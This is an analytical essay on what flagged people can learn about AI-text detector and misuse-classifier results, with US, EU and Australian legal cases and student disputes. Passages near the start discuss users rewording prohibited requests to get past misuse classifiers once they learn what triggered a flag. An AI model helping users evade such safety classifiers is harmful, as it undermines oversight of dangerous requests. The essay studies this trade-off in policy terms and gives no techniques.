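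### From public posts to private AI use

Users of an AI model, like social media users, are mostly subject to a company's own rules. By the Commission's count, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms rather than the law. The finding that explanations written by bots did no worse than those written by people is encouraging for AI companies, which could not write millions of notices by hand.

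Other parts of the Reddit research apply less well to AI-use monitoring. A Reddit moderator who explains a formatting rule wants the user to post again in the right format. A user who learns which phrase triggered a misuse classifier may reword a prohibited request and, if the new wording gets through, would also count as compliant in Zhou and colleagues' measure. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold elsewhere because Reddit's moderation is unusually visible. Other Reddit users can read a removal message and learn from it, but a private chat has no onlookers, so the effect Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found on other people in a thread would have no equivalent there.

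The moderation studies treat fewer later removals as an improvement, but fewer flags from an AI-text detector are harder to interpret. Honest students who get fewer flags after changing their style to avoid false accusations have only adapted to the detector's mistakes. A university could not tell from its flag counts whether disclosure had reduced cheating, taught cheats to reword their text or made honest students write worse.

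AI companies could find out more, because they hold the conversations. A company could randomly assign flagged users to receive a bare notice, one that names the rule, or one that names the rule and shows the item that triggered the flag. It could then compare how many users in each group appealed, won their appeals or stopped using the service. To tell whether users had changed their behavior or learned to avoid detection, trained reviewers would have to read a sample of later conversations that the classifier did not flag, without knowing which notice each user had received. This would intrude on users' privacy. For the most dangerous subjects, the company might reasonably refuse to give anyone the most detailed notice, and then the experiment would not cover the cases where evasion matters most.

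The DSA's appeal rights also fit private AI use poorly. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, and ordinary chatbot conversations are not spread that way. Even if AI companies voluntarily accepted outside review, reviewers would face the same difficulty that has hampered Appeals Centre Europe, because a company that restricts a banned customer's data export may have the only copy of the flagged conversation.

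## What the law requires the accuser to show

The Digital Services Act covers only certain online services, and a company can comply with its notice rules without revealing a score. Other laws apply more broadly. The US Constitution limits how public bodies such as state universities may punish people, and EU data-protection law gives people rights against both companies and public bodies.

### Due process in the United States

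The US Constitution forbids government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Property here includes a state benefit, a job that an employee can lose only for good cause, and a pupil's place at a public school. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors that decide how much procedure a person is due: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

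George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency decided that he had recovered, and his payments stopped without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing beforehand. In its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court noted that he would get back pay if he won later and that such decisions usually depended on routine medical reports. The agency also told recipients its tentative view, summarised the evidence, and let their representatives see everything it had relied on. The Court accepted the lack of a prior hearing partly because of this disclosure, so a public university that withheld a detector's report could not easily use the case to justify skipping the hearing as well.

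Suppose a public university has the same numbers as the conference in the earlier example, and 5% of its students broke the rule. Its detector flags 800 students who broke the rule and 190 who did not. If staff need half an hour to give each flagged student the report and read the reply, they spend 495 hours. If half of the innocent students clear themselves, the university avoids 95 wrongful findings and spends about five hours of staff time on each. If only 1% of students had broken the rule, it would spend under two hours on each, because a larger share of the flagged students would be innocent. Courts don't do this calculation, but it shows how the three factors interact. Five hours is little time to spend preventing a wrongful expulsion, but perhaps a lot to spend sparing a student an unwarranted request to rewrite an essay.

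In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court applied due process to pupils whom schools in Columbus, Ohio, had suspended for up to ten days. It held that a school must tell the pupil the charge and, if the pupil denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the pupil's side. This can happen in a short conversation soon after the incident. The Court said that longer suspensions or expulsions may require more.

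*Goss* entitles a pupil to an explanation of the evidence, but not necessarily to the evidence itself. An explanation is often enough when a teacher has seen a fight, because the pupil was there and can describe it. A student who is told only that software classified an essay as AI-written can dispute only the conclusion. To give the kind of explanation the Court had in mind, a school would at least have to identify the passages and say what the software reported about them.

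Three years later, in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz*, the Court required much less procedure for academic dismissals than for disciplinary ones. A public university therefore owes more procedure to a student it accuses of cheating than to one whose essay it marks down as weak. An instructor who sees a high AI-detection score and lowers the mark without making an accusation may avoid the disciplinary procedure, and the student may never learn of the score.

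The Court's strongest statement on hidden evidence is in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his security clearance, and with it his job, because of statements by informants he could not question and whose reports he could not read. The Court wrote that when government action seriously injures a person and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. But it decided the case on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. Lawyers can quote the principle, but the case did not settle when the Constitution requires disclosure.

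None of these cases binds a private university, private employer or AI company, because due process limits only what government does. Private organisations are bound mainly by contract and by procedures they have promised to follow, and students accused of using AI have sued under contract. If a private university promises in its handbook to show accused students the evidence, a court may hold it to that promise. Without that promise, students have much less to enforce. An AI company writes its own terms of service, and its customers can usually insist only on the appeal those terms offer. Some statutes require private firms to disclose information, notably in credit reporting.

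### Secret scores in American courts

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The software compared the growth in test results among a teacher's students with the statewide average. The district defined effectiveness by this score and aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. SAS treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets and did not show them to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers was unable to reproduce the scores, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district would not recalculate one teacher's score because that would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district,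 which might have changed everyone else's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers wanted independent tests, but their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court ruled in 1982 that this denied them due process, although they knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director. The Texas court held that teachers likewise needed a way to check that their scores were accurate, meaning only that SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data.

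The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim, but it did not order SAS to reveal anything. It wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The two sides settled in October 2017, before a trial, according to Education Week (2017). The district agreed not to use the scores to fire a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

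The teachers lost their separate claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be used at all. To defeat that claim, a public body needs only a rational reason for its policy, and the court accepted that governments may use "blunt tools". It described a Tennessee decision that upheld similar scores with a 68% confidence level because a civil court can decide a case with 51% confidence. That comparison is mistaken because neither a confidence level nor a detector's score is the probability that the verdict is right. But if other courts follow the same approach, a public university could lawfully use a mediocre detector, provided students can check what it did in their own case.

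Students accused on the basis of a detector are better placed than the controllers in one respect, because they still have the essay. But they can't repeat the test if only staff have access to the detector, or if the vendor has retired the version that flagged them, as Pangram has done with one version.

A year before the Houston ruling, Wisconsin's highest court had accepted a risk score calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. It rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not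 disclose how the program weighted its factors.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check a score without knowing how the program had produced it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but upheld his sentence. He had the same report as the judge, including the scores and 21 questions and answers about matters such as his earlier arrests, so he could correct the answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. The court distinguished *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen.

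The Wisconsin court restricted how judges use the scores. Judges may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that the developer has kept its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk people, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias. These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help a defendant show that a particular score is wrong.

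The decision also depended on a generous reading of the sentencing judge's actions. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, but later said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Wisconsin court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. Houston's school district also claimed its score was only one factor, but the Texas court did not believe it, because the district had instructed managers in its own policies to remove teachers with low scores. A misconduct panel that calls a detector's result "supporting evidence" would be in a stronger position if it could explain what the result supported.

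### Idaho's budget formula

The longest of these disputes, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012 and concerns adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho whose state-run care budgets had been cut. Software calculated each person's budget from an assessor's answers to questions such as whether the person needed help eating. The Associated Press (2016) reported that Idaho first called the formula a trade secret, then offered to share it with the plaintiffs if they kept it confidential. They refused. An appeals court held in 2015 that the state's notices had to give the reason for a budget cut in enough detail for the person to prepare a reply.

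Disclosure revealed how weak the formula was. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a ruling by the federal court in Idaho, the state started with 3,512 records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them to build the formula. The state's own staff estimated that 10% to 15% of participants would get too little. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. The court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits.

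The state also withheld the booklet in which assessors scored each person's abilities and behaviour. Participants could look at particular answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher argued that copying would reduce its sales. It also argued that secrecy stopped people from learning how to score well on the test, which is the same gaming argument made for keeping AI monitors' evidence secret.

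The court weighed the publisher's concerns against the three *Mathews* factors. The risk of error was substantial because assessors copied scores by hand from one page to another, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Nobody could prove such an error at a hearing that excluded the booklet. The publisher would lose little if the court released only the pages relevant to the appeal and restricted what people could do with them. The court ordered the state to let participants see the relevant pages and present them at hearings, to test and improve the formula, and to define the vague "health and safety" standard used to decide appeals. It also required the state to find each participant a competent person who had committed to helping with the appeal, because many had no guardian and could not have used the evidence alone.

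The state agreed to replace the formula and chose a new assessment, whose publisher would not let participants read the manual. In 2023 a judge ruled against withholding the manual from them throughout the process, saying this "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants. The Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that the judge suggested disclosing the manual when a budget cut raised doubts about the assessor. If the parties could not agree on that, they could give participants access to independent assessors who had read the manual and could testify.

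The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to begin again. Idaho still had no new formula in March 2025, when the court held it in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). The dispute over the manual was only one cause of the delay, since the state had already chosen to postpone the new assessment. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, participants keep the highest budget they have received since July 2011 until the new system is ready, and can request the full assessment booklet.

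A university could face the same choice if a detector's vendor refused to let students test its product. The Texas and Idaho courts both treated such a refusal as the public body's responsibility, since it had chosen the vendor. Universities could avoid this by asking vendors, before signing a contract, what they will let an accused student see.

### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies, so a student can use it, and so can a developer whose account an AI company has closed. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. To get this copy, they do not have to prove that software made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. By the same reasoning, a detector's score for a named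 student's essay should be personal data, and so should a misuse classifier's score for a customer's message. An organisation can withhold material that would harm other people's rights, and national laws add exceptions.

People have stronger rights when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

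Most universities would reply that a member of staff decides whether a student cheated, not the detector. The Court of Justice narrowed this defence in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but not the weights, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the customer could get an explanation from neither the bank, which would not know how the score had been calculated, nor the agency, which would not have to say.

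The same problem can arise when a university uses a detector. If panels almost always follow the score, the vendor's scoring may count as the decision, and Article 22 would apply even though people approved the result at a meeting. If a panel reads drafts, talks to the student and sometimes dismisses a flag, Article 22 probably would not apply. The court did not specify how often people have to disagree with a score before they are no longer drawing strongly on it.

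An AI company's automated block may involve no human, as when Claude switches a user to a weaker model. Article 22 still requires a significant effect, and a switch that the user can reverse in a minute is unlikely to have one. Permanently closing an account that someone needs for work is more likely to have one.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" means. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which would not explain the result. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The law firm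 CMS adds in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) that a detailed account of every step would not be enough either.

The explanation has to concern the person who asked, so a general page about how a detector works would not be enough. A student could expect to learn what text the software processed after removing headings and references, and how it calculated the percentage in the report from its sentence scores. An AI company would have to say whether it had used the customer's messages, files or account history.

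The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This works for credit, where an applicant might learn that a higher income would have helped. The approach works poorly for text detectors, because a list of sentences to reword does little to help someone contest a flag. The Court said only that such information could be appropriate, so an operator can look for another way to explain its result.

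A company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person should see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In Houston, the vendor kept its method secret and the public body had to stop relying on it, whereas the European approach lets a company keep using its score, though a judge or regulator may examine the method. CMS notes that much remains unsettled, including how much a company must hand over and how the authority will protect it.

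These rights could become narrower under GDPR amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. An organisation could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice allowed a dental patient to request records to prepare a claim against the dentist. A student who requests their data to gather evidence for an appeal is in a similar position, and the new wording would give the university an argument for refusing. The proposal would also make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made it.

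### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for decisions that a person makes with the help of software, which is how universities say they use detectors. It gives someone the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation, from the organisation that used the AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies whether or not a human made the final decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

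Annex III covers areas such as education and employment. In education, it includes systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests, such as software that watches a remote exam. Whether a take-home essay counts as a test is less certain, although the annex also lists systems that evaluate what students have learned. In employment, it includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or monitor how staff behave at work. A misuse classifier that an AI company runs on ordinary customers fits none of these categories, so Article 86 would rarely help someone who has lost a chatbot account.

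On paper, the right in Article 86 has existed since August 2, 2026, the date the Act originally set for most of its provisions. Amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the Annex III rules now apply from December 2, 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the test for what counts as high-risk and the duties of those who make and use such systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it.

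Probably no one can use the Article 86 right yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the amendments moved this cut-off to December 2027 as well. A university that receives an Article 86 request today therefore has good grounds for refusing it. For a detector already in use, the right might not apply even after December 2027 unless the vendor significantly changes its design. Until the right applies, students in the EU have to rely on the GDPR.

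### What a flagged person can ask for

The table shows what each body of law offers someone flagged by an AI-use monitor. Several entries are untested for these monitors because they rest on cases about credit, benefits, sentencing or teachers' jobs.

| Law | Reasons | Data | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US due process, against a public body | The charge and an explanation of the evidence | Usually, if the person needs it to answer | Yes, if the decision relied on it | A way to check a decisive score, but not necessarily the code |
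| US contract, against a private organisation | Whatever it promised | Whatever it promised | Whatever it promised | Rarely |
| GDPR, any decision | Not from the right of access alone | A copy of the person's own data | Probably, as personal data | No |
| GDPR, decision by software alone or drawing strongly on its score | How the software reached the result | Which data it used, and how | Probably | The procedure and principles in plain terms, with disputed secrets going to a court or regulator |
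| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |

An American student at a public university may therefore have a stronger claim to test a detector than a European student. But an American who loses an account with an AI company has far weaker rights than a European customer of the same company. None of these laws expressly entitles the person to the monitor's false positive rate or threshold. The flagged person could argue that the false positive rate is part of the risk of a wrong decision under *Mathews*, and that the threshold is part of the procedure a company "actually applied" under the GDPR, and a court could accept those arguments.

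## Students accused of using AI

Turnitin hides its AI report from students by default, so what an accused student learns depends on the university's rules, and often on one member of staff. The AI report stays hidden even if an instructor lets students see the similarity report, which compares their text with published sources and other papers.

### What the report contains and who shares it

According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide for staff, the copy that an instructor can download and share contains a cover sheet, followed by the percentage score with answers to common questions, and then the essay with suspect passages highlighted. One colour marks text that the software classifies as written by a chatbot, and another marks text it classifies as written by a chatbot and then reworded by a paraphrasing tool.

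The highlighting shows which sentences crossed the threshold, but not by how much or why. Turnitin accepts that it can't always say which features led to a particular prediction, because its model combines many learned patterns. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* may also mislead students. It describes the percentage as the amount of text that the tool considers at least 98% likely to come from AI. Turnitin's FAQ doesn't give the 98% figure, and a student could easily mistake it for a 98% chance of guilt.

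At the University of Melbourne, students get better access to the report as a case becomes more serious. While staff only have concerns, an instructor can share the report but doesn't have to. The instructor may also ask the student to explain the essay or hand over drafts, and the student may decline. Once the university makes a formal allegation, its *Academic misconduct process* lets the student review the evidence, reply in writing or in person, and submit their own evidence before anyone decides. The university sends written reasons within five business days of the decision, and the student then has 20 working days to appeal.

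American universities that use Turnitin also have different policies. Arcadia University gives the report only to staff, so that they can interpret the score in context before sharing it. UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide lets staff share the report but asks them not to require students to refer to the score. According to the University at Buffalo's *Turnitin Similarity and AI Detection Reports and PeerMark*, instructors must offer the student a meeting before filing a report of academic dishonesty.

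Good rules don't guarantee a useful hearing. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the University of Melbourne's student magazine, Farrago, describes a student whom the university accused four months after they submitted an essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50%. The hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, which was whether the student could think of a reason the writing had come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation the following week. The student had seen the evidence, but to answer the question they had to explain the detector's behaviour, which even Turnitin can't always do.

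Australian Catholic University stopped using its AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. One of the students it cleared, a nursing student, waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript, and thinks this contributed to her missing out on a graduate job.

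A paramedic student at ACU, whose essay the AI detector scored at 84%, asked for further evidence. The university sent a copy of the essay, identical to the AI report but without the highlighting. ACU says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, but emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC indicate that it regularly relied on the report alone. Under a rule like ACU's or Melbourne's, a student who can see the whole file and finds only the detector's report in it already has a defence.

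Accusations continued after ACU dropped the detector. In September 2025 a student complained online about being accused over how they had recorded someone's heart rate. When an accusation comes from a marker's suspicion, there is no detector score to disclose, and the student needs to know what made the marker suspicious.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, submitted an essay for a world civilization course in November 2024. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support program had helped him with it. Turnitin's AI detector scored the essay 100%, and the professor gave it a zero. Newby and the professor met on November 20, and the professor filed a violation report citing the score. Newby replied in writing the same day that he had not used AI. His parents had run the essay through two other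 detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both put the chance that AI had written it at 0%.

The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible on December 3 and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He advised Newby to write back that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, complaining that the university had given him neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. The same officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

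Newby sued in July 2025. On January 28, 2026, the judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). Newby knew the score and the professor's reasoning when he first replied. The opinion does not mention whether he also saw the highlighted essay. It would have told him little, because at a score of 100% the highlighting covers every sentence that Turnitin evaluated.

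Marber based the ruling on procedure and the professor's email, not on whether Turnitin was accurate. He held that the email undermined the accusation and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also broken its own code of conduct, which promised accused students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard. Newby had no adviser, and the officer did not consider the results from the other two detectors. Marber also wrote that a right of appeal meant little if the officer who made the decision also heard the appeal.

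Those two clean results were weak evidence because, as explained earlier, detectors can miss AI text. Adelphi could have considered them, explained why they didn't persuade it, and perhaps upheld the finding. The judge objected that it had ignored them. The law firm Steptoe treats the case as a warning against relying too heavily on detectors in its *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. The ruling more strongly supports the firm's other advice, to let students challenge a detector's reliability during the misconduct process.

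The ruling has limited reach because it comes from a trial-level court and because New York judges ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or substantially departed from its own rules.

### Yang v. Neprash

Haishan Yang was a third-year doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, a public university. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that allowed class materials but banned AI tools. Four faculty graders suspected he had used one. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they found that his answers differed from his earlier writing, included ideas the course had not covered, and had some wording that exactly matched ChatGPT's answers.

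Yang sent a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate helped him present evidence and question witnesses. A five-member panel found unanimously that he had probably used AI, and the university expelled him. He also lost his right to stay in the United States as a student. Yang objected to an AI-probability score in the record. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel did not rely on the score but on the graders' judgement, irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony.

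Yang lost in two courts. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled that the university had given him detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal, which is much more than *Goss v. Lopez* requires for a short suspension. *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge also dismissed with prejudice the claim that the expulsion was arbitrary, so Yang can't bring it again. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026.

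Yang complained to the Court of Appeals that the university had not given him a link to some of the AI-generated material until the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the AI evidence for months and had been able to challenge it. He also complained that the chair had stopped his advocate's attempt to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to rebut the university's comparison. The chair did so because the panel "does not create new evidence" at hearings.

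These decisions were lawful, but they made the comparison harder to test. ChatGPT gives different answers each time, so a match with one of them means more if the graders asked the question only a few times than if they asked it fifty times and kept the closest answer. An accused student needs the prompts and all of ChatGPT's answers, not only the matching ones, early enough to repeat the exercise. It would also help to know how closely the other candidates' answers matched ChatGPT's, because students who took the same course may use the same examples.

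### The University of Michigan suit

A pending federal case in Michigan shows how much the prompts used to generate comparison texts can matter. An undergraduate sued University of Michigan officials and instructors in February 2026 after the university found that she had used AI on papers for an introductory course. According to GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, her complaint says the accusation was based on judgements about her writing style and comparisons with AI output. She alleges that her instructor generated the comparison texts by giving an AI model her own outline and the instructor's feedback.

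If the instructor generated the comparison essay from the Michigan student's outline, its resemblance to her paper is poor evidence, because it would share her points whether or not she had used AI. The Minnesota graders reportedly entered only the exam questions, so their comparison didn't have this flaw. The Michigan student could object to the method only because she knew what the instructor had typed in. A bare statement that her paper closely resembled AI output would not have told her that.

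She also says that her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders make her writing formal and carefully structured, and that instructors can mistake this for AI. Her appeal stopped while another university office reviewed her civil rights complaint, but the sanctions stayed in force. If she rewrote the essays, the instructor who had accused her would grade them. These are her allegations, and the university doesn't comment on pending cases.

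By late July 2026, the court had ruled only on her anonymity. The judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, according to the decision reproduced by Reason. A student who goes to court over a detector or a marker's hunch may therefore be publicly linked to the accusation and, as in this case, to a medical history. A fair process inside the university serves most accused students better.

### Disputes settled without a court

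In October 2026, a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F she had received after being accused of submitting AI-generated work, according to *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026).

In an earlier dispute at the same university, Leigh Burrell got a zero on a mock cover letter worth 15% of her grade in a required writing course. Her professor explained in a brief note that he thought AI had written it, as The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) recounts. She sent the head of the English department a 15-page file of time-stamped screenshots and notes from her writing process, and the university restored her grade, according to DevX's *Students recording homework sessions to counter AI accusations*.

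Students in England and Wales can take a complaint further without suing, by going to the OIA, the student ombudsman. The OIA has dealt with withheld evidence. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises one case in which a university questioned an international student orally about an assignment because Turnitin had reported a high percentage of AI text. A panel then found that the student had used AI and colluded with another person.

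The OIA accepted the finding of collusion. On the AI charge, it decided that the university had not shown what evidence led the panel to its conclusion, and that this could have harmed the student's ability to appeal. The panel had also recorded that the student admitted using AI to paraphrase, but according to the transcript, the student had spoken of using Google to find synonyms. The university had not looked at the student's notes and drafts, although asking for them was part of its own procedures. The OIA recommended that the university start again and give the student all the relevant information.

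The student evidently knew about Turnitin's result, so the missing disclosure was more about the panel's reasoning than the score. The transcript was as useful as any detector report would have been, because it revealed the false admission.

### Choosing counter-evidence

Students can use drafts to answer an accusation whatever the detector's score. Burrell chose her screenshots after receiving a note that gave only her professor's belief that she had used AI. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a law student who had spent eight weeks on an appellate brief and kept extensive records, including her instructor's feedback. Her school dismissed the case entirely. The detector's report matters more when the student has an innocent explanation for particular passages.

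| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | How the AI report helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and drafts | How the argument developed | Students may not keep them, and a cheat can invent them | It identifies the passages to document |
| Version history or a keystroke log | Whether the text grew gradually or arrived at once | It misses work on paper or in another program | It identifies the paragraphs to replay |
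| Oral questioning | Whether the student understands the work | Nervous students do badly, and a cheat can study the essay | Slightly, since most questions concern the whole essay |
| Earlier essays | The student's usual style | Style changes with the subject and with help | It identifies the passages to compare |
| Another detector's result | Very little | Many detectors miss AI text | Hardly at all |
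| An innocent cause, such as a template or grammar tool | Why the software may have reacted | The cause may itself break the course's rules | A great deal, since the passages must match |

A post in a question session that Turnitin (2025) ran for teachers illustrates the last row. A teacher had given a pupil sentence starters and individual help. The pupil's work was not flagged on its first two submissions but scored 26% on the third. The highlighted parts were those the teacher had helped to write. Anyone who knew about the help could explain the result if they saw the highlights, but not from the score alone.

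Using permitted AI tools can also cause a flag. In the same session, a composition teacher reported that an essay received an AI score of 100% after the student used the AI assistant in Turnitin's Clarity, which the teacher had allowed. Turnitin replied that it was working on distinguishing its assistant's text from other AI text. Until it does, such a student needs the chat log and the assignment rules more than the score.

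The Curtin Student Guild, the student union at an Australian university, advises accused students to read all the evidence and respond to the highlighted sections. This works well when the report highlights a few paragraphs, but a student whose report highlights 84% of the essay, as the paramedic student's did, still has to respond to most of it.

Students should also ask when the software scored their paper. Turnitin changed its English model again in October 2026 and expects scores to shift as it updates its detector, though a paper keeps its old score unless someone resubmits it. A student who resubmits an essay months later may get a different score. The update could be the reason, and the change doesn't necessarily show that either score was right.

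Hao points out that keystroke logs or video of the writing session can support or clarify what a detector finds. But a panel still has to believe the student's records. In another case on the ombudsman's website, in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a postgraduate's essay had a high Turnitin score and apparently invented references. The student submitted earlier versions of the essay and the correct sources, but the university upheld the allegation and failed the student on the module.

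Oral questioning is unsuitable for some students. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes an autistic student with anxiety and depression who had recently been bereaved. The student could not attend a panel and offered notes and planning instead. The Michigan student says that in-person confrontation distresses her. A university that accepts only one kind of proof will wrongly punish some honest students who can't produce it.

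Universities can also ask accused students for too much proof. ACU staff asked for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university has since ended. A search history exposes much more of a person's life than an essay does, and a student threatened with repeating a course can't easily refuse to hand it over.

### Honest students who rewrite their work

An accusation can lead honest authors to adjust to a detector, which the earlier account of gaming assumed they rarely do because they don't expect a flag. Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, a story from the American public broadcaster NPR, describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland who had been accused three times in one school year. She now runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, although she wrote them herself, which adds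 about half an hour to each assignment.

In September, Ostovitz's teacher sent her a screenshot giving a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on a piece about music. Edward Tian, who runs GPTZero, says a score under 50% from his product means the text is more likely human. Ostovitz sent a message asking the teacher to try a different detector, got no answer and lost marks. In November her mother met the teacher, who had never seen the message and no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. The score made the accusation look weak, but seeing it didn't help Ostovitz until the teacher, who could change the mark, heard her reply.

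Other students record their screens for hours while they do homework, according to The Star. This protects them without changing what they write, so it harms their education less than rewording honest sentences, but it takes time and intrudes on their privacy. These individual reports show that some honest students write defensively, but not how many, and students who talk to journalists have probably had worse experiences than most.

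Withholding a university's score doesn't stop students from writing for the detector, since they can consult other detectors. The University of Melbourne warns that many free ones are inaccurate and falsely report AI text to sell "humaniser" tools to anxious students, and that its own detector often flags humanised text. An official score that students could check before submitting would spare them the worst of these tools, but it would also encourage everyone to write for the detector.

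### Why staff keep the scores

Teachers and vendors have several reasons for not showing students the scores. Turnitin describes the score as a signal that should start a conversation, and its employees told teachers that knowing a student's voice and habits is the most reliable guide. A student who opens a report alone and sees "60%" has no one to explain what the figure means. An English teacher in the session with 12 years' experience said pupils had flushed and trembled when he raised a score, and he wanted to be more confident before doing so.

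Staff misread scores too, as the teacher who marked Ostovitz down may have done. The University of Bristol's *New Turnitin AI writing score column in the Assignment Inbox* describes a safeguard that keeps scores blurred until staff scroll through and accept a disclaimer. The same disclaimer could accompany a student's copy, and Turnitin's download already includes answers to common questions.

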